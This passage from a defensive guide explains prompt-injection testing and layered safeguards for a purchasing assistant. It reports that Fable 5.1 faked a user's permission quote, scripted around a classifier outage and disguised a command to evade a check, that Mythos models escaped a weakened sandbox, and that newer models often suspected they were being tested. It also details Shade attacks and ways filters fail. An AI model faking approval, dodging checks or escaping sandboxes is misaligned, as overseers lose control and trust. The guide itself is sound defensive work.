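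The other two tests used Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its injections by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operates ordinary software through the screen. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned in writing before acting. The safeguard in the browser test was auto mode, which combines a probe that inspects tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The other two tests used only the probe.

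| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

In the browser test, at least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and in 11 with Opus 5. With auto mode, the numbers fell to one and zero. The probe alone was much less effective. On Opus 4.8, it removed about 70% of the successful attacks in coding but only 28% in computer use. A company therefore cannot assume that a safeguard's result in one kind of work holds for another.

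The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the result of zero failures in 129 scenarios, but mentions that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result depends on auto mode, and 129 scenarios are not many. Even if they were a random sample of real situations, a system that failed in 2.3% of situations would have a 5% chance of passing all 129. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *r* takes about 3/*r* scenarios without a failure, or 300 for a rate of 1%.

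Anthropic repeated the browser test in September with 110 environments, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. But Anthropic says these attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7. The result shows that auto mode stops strong attacks written for a different target. It is weak evidence of how well auto mode would stop an attacker who has had time to practise against it.

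### What repeated attempts add up to

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, built from attacks submitted to public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition behind it. The version in the July system card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

The table compares measured results with what the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, predicts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating software through a screen. Neither of these older series used the same test as the other three rows.

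| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, because a true rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%. It cannot explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol or the older models. If attempts were independent, an attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt rather than the 200th.

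The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the July computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. At that average rate of 0.54%, the formula predicts that attacks would succeed in about nine of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts each, but all the successes were in one scenario. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the attacker is facing a hard scenario, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

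In general, if scenario *i* falls to a single attempt with probability *q*ᵢ, the share of *n* scenarios that fall within *k* attempts is

[ (1 − (1 − *q*₁)^*k*) + … + (1 − (1 − *q*ₙ)^*k*) ] / *n*

This is never higher than what the formula gives for the average of the *q*ᵢ, and it is much lower when a few scenarios account for most of the successes. Similar attacks also lower it, because a model that resists one injection will probably resist a reworded copy.

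By contrast, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, and a prediction based on the first attempt would then be too low. The formula is only a rough guide, so a developer who wants to know what happens after 50 attempts has to run them all.

Dependence between attempts matters less to a criminal who sends one email to many companies. If 1,000 purchasing assistants each read the email and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, two will obey on average, whether or not their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is about 86%. If all the assistants run the same model with the same settings and fail together, that chance could be as low as 0.2%, but then all 1,000 would obey. A company that runs many copies of one assistant should therefore plan for several to fail on the same day.

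### Layers that miss the same attacks

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat both layers independently, because the probe checks what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. The layers do act at different points, but this does not make their mistakes independent. For any two filters,

share missed by both = (share missed by the first) × (share of those that the second also misses)

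Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the second filter misses ten of the 100 attacks that passed the first, and the pair misses 1%. If both have the same weakness, they miss the same 100 attacks, and the pair misses 10%, no better than one filter. If their mistakes never overlap, the pair misses nothing. A company that knows only that each filter catches 90% can therefore conclude only that the pair misses between 0% and 10%.

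A false account number in a supplier's bill could get past both filters, but checking it against the supplier register would catch it. Adding a layer that uses different information is usually better than adding a second model that checks the same text.

Anthropic's September results contain good evidence on overlap. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios.

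| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probe | Attempts that succeeded, with probe | Share of the success rate left | Scenarios broken, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 35 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant model without the probe, but Fable 5.1 was more resistant once both had it. The probe cut successful attacks by four-fifths on Opus 5 but by only one-fifth on Sonnet 5, so most attacks that could get past Sonnet 5 could apparently get past the probe too. A company that assumed the probe would help Sonnet 5 as much as it helped Opus 5 would have expected about 4% of attacks to succeed, a quarter of the measured rate.

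The results for Opus 5 also show why a detection rate can mislead. The probe stopped most attempts, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke every scenario. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker rarely knows the system in such detail and risks detection with every attempt. But detection is a risk to the attacker only if the company acts on alarms. For example, if it blocks a sender after three flagged documents, an attacker using that address would be blocked before making 200 attempts.

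### A safeguard that passed work to a weaker model

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Coding tasks often trigger Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, which hands them to Opus 4.8. In the September test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

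Results were similar with the stronger Shade. Opus 4.8 took over about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without following an injection. The classifier chose which requests went to which model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In the browser test, the fallback to older models occurred in 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The other eight succeeded without it. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback made no measurable difference. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact, but Fable 5.2 kept the same fallback.

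Testing each defence separately would not have revealed this problem. A test of the misuse classifier would show it blocking risky requests, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would show strong resistance to injection. A company has to test the route a real task takes, including what happens after a filter triggers.

### How far to trust published figures

Most of these numbers come from companies testing their own products or from a benchmark they helped build. Dziemian and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as staff of government institutes in Britain and the United States. Outside involvement makes crude bias less likely, but the results are still not independent of the companies whose models the benchmark ranks.

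The choice of attacks and scenarios also affects the measured attack success rates. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, which makes its benchmark harder than a random sample of submissions. The browser test ensures that the model encounters every injection, whereas a real agent might never open the poisoned page. Both choices raise the measured rates. However, no benchmark includes attacks that haven't been invented yet, or the particular files and tools of one purchasing department.

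Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence. In September, Gray Swan tested Claude models without their injection probes but with the usual misuse classifiers. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. On that version of the benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. The success rate against most of the others was between 24% and 53%. The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends on conditions that outsiders cannot check. The July result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

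Figures from different versions of a test also can't be compared directly. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, although the model had not become weaker. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the tests included fallbacks.

Settings can change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" (without written reasoning) had used reasoning because a default in Anthropic's service had changed. In July, Anthropic had reported that 0.39% of computer-use attacks succeeded on Opus 5 without reasoning. The corrected figure was 3.57%, although including fallbacks may account for some of the increase.

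A summary can also leave out an important qualification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic reports similar or better results on every injection test, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, a caveat that a buyer who read only the announcement would miss. In agent tests, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

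Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company can reduce the problem by testing with its own document templates and realistic names, and by comparing test results with logs from normal work.

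### The purchasing assistant's defences in order

To follow the NCSC's advice, the company has to restrict the assistant's account until it could accept the harm a thief could do with it. It adds filters afterwards. The order below puts controls that do not depend on the wording of an attack ahead of those that do.

1. **Access.** The assistant uses a temporary account limited to one supplier's folder and to saving drafts. This comes first because it limits the damage from every later failure, including faults nobody has thought of.
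2. **Routes out.** The program that displays answers loads no remote images, fetches no link previews and shows addresses as plain text. Letters about steel brackets rarely need pictures, so the buyer loses very little. This also follows OWASP's advice to check a model's output before another program uses it.
3. **Values that move money or data.** Software compares every recipient and bank account with the supplier register. If an account number has changed, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, because the email announcing the change may come from the thief.
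4. **Approval.** The buyer reads each letter and sends it from the mail program. The assistant has no way to press the button.
5. **Context.** Each supplier gets a new session. For simple price comparisons, a separate model extracts the figures into fixed fields, and the buyer can open the original offer to look for conditions that no field records.
6. **The model and its provider's safeguards.** The company compares complete set-ups on its own tasks, with probes and fallbacks switched on, and does not pick a model from a table of results without safeguards.
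7. **The company's own filters.** An input filter checks suppliers' documents, and an output filter checks letters for other suppliers' terms. Both start by recording alarms without blocking anything, until the company knows how many false ones to expect.

Filters come last because they need tuning and will sometimes fail, so the company should not have to rely on them to prevent a disaster. They can still catch harm that the earlier controls allow, such as a hint about a rival's offer in a letter to an approved address, and alert the company to attempted attacks.

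Software should accept approval only from a channel that the model cannot write to, such as the buyer's own click. A sentence in the context saying that the buyer has agreed is not enough, because the model may have written it. While monitoring its own staff's work, Anthropic found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something and made up a quotation from the user giving permission. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

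The company can check the design by assuming that the model follows the instructions in the white paragraph of Norbury Steel's renewal offer and that every filter misses them. When the assistant tries to open the rival quotes, the file store denies access. When it drafts a letter containing the contract terms to the outside address, the recipient check rejects the address. If the PDF also contains a thief's account number, that number does not match the one in the register. Each of these events leaves a record, and none of the three controls depends on recognising an injection.

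A misleading comparison would still get through. A buyer who saw the price from the signed contract beside the one in the draft could notice a wrong figure, but an omitted delivery charge would be harder to spot. For a large contract, someone should read both documents.

A company may want the assistant to send routine letters overnight, when nobody is there to approve them. This removes the fourth control, so the others matter more. The company could limit automatic letters to acknowledgements built from a fixed template, with a registered recipient and a reference number that software has checked. Anything containing a price or free text would wait for approval in the morning. If the business needs an assistant that accepts offers on its own, but could not tolerate the consequences of a bad one, the NCSC's conclusion applies and the task may not suit a language model.

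### What to do when a safeguard stops working

A filter can be unavailable as well as wrong. Anthropic describes an outage of the auto-mode classifier during which a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get round future outages and saved it for reuse. In another case, a faulty security check blocked all the model's version-control commands, and the model rewrote a command so the check wouldn't recognise it. In both cases the model was trying to finish its task.

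The software that carries out tool calls should therefore refuse any call without a verdict from the classifier. The buyer may have to wait an hour, which is annoying but safer than letting calls through unchecked. The assistant should also not be able to edit the checks, their settings or the scripts that run at the start of its next session.

File restrictions need the same treatment. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but keeping passwords out of an assistant's reach prevents it from using them at all.

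### Logs

After an incident, the company has to reconstruct what the assistant read and did. A useful log records the buyer's request, every document and its sender, each tool call and its result, the filters' scores and decisions, and any approval, along with what the buyer saw on screen. It should also name the model that produced each answer, because otherwise a company using Fable 5.1 could not discover that its failures came from Opus 4.8.

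Refused calls are among the most useful log entries. An attempt to open another supplier's folder while comparing one offer has few innocent explanations, so it can trigger an immediate alert. Random samples often miss rare events, so software should search all the logs for specific events. People should also read a sample to find problems that nobody thought to search for.

The log will contain contracts, quotes and perhaps the injected instructions. The assistant must not be able to read or alter it, and only the staff who investigate incidents need full access. The company also has to decide how long to keep it. Deleting logs after a week protects suppliers' data but removes the records needed to trace an attack discovered more than a week after it happened.

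### Retesting

A company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool, a filter or the kinds of document the assistant reads. It should also test at regular intervals, because providers make changes too. A new version of a safeguard can matter more than a new model. In an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A bad update could raise the success rate by just as much.

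Each round needs three sets of tasks:

- A fixed set of attacks, which shows whether a change has reopened an old weakness. The company has to run the old and new versions on the same set, with the same settings.
- New attacks by a person or program that knows the defences and can try repeatedly. The result should give the number of attempts and the share of scenarios broken, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.
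- Ordinary tasks without an attack, to count false alarms and unfinished work.

A fixed set of test attacks becomes less useful over time. Anthropic stopped using one outside benchmark after several of its models had scored at or near the maximum, because the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. A company whose system gets a perfect score on last year's attacks should likewise write harder ones. It can keep the old set as a quick check before each release.

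Testers should use a copy of the system with invented suppliers and prices, and switch off one layer at a time. If the results stay the same without the input filter, either the filter adds no protection or the test contains no attack that only the filter would catch.

### When an attack succeeds

If an alert shows that the assistant tried to open three rivals' folders after reading an offer, the company should respond in roughly this order.

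1. Disable the assistant's account and cancel its unfinished actions. Software or an administrator has to do this, because telling a misled agent to stop may not work, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.
2. Save the logs, the offer and the full context before anything deletes them.
3. Search for other sessions that read the same document or anything from the same sender. Stored notes and summaries need checking as well.
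4. Establish what left the company. The file store's and mail server's own records are better evidence than the assistant's account of what it did. Change any password the assistant could read, and tell the people whose data has leaked where the law or a contract requires it.
5. Call the supplier on a known number. Someone may have broken into its mailbox and be sending the same offer to other customers.
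6. Add the attack to the fixed test set, along with several versions that use the same technique in different words. Correct the control that should have stopped it, then run all three sets of tests before switching the assistant back on.

Staff should practise these steps before they need them, particularly the first. If an alert arrives on a Friday evening and the only administrator who can disable the account is on holiday, the assistant will keep running until Monday.
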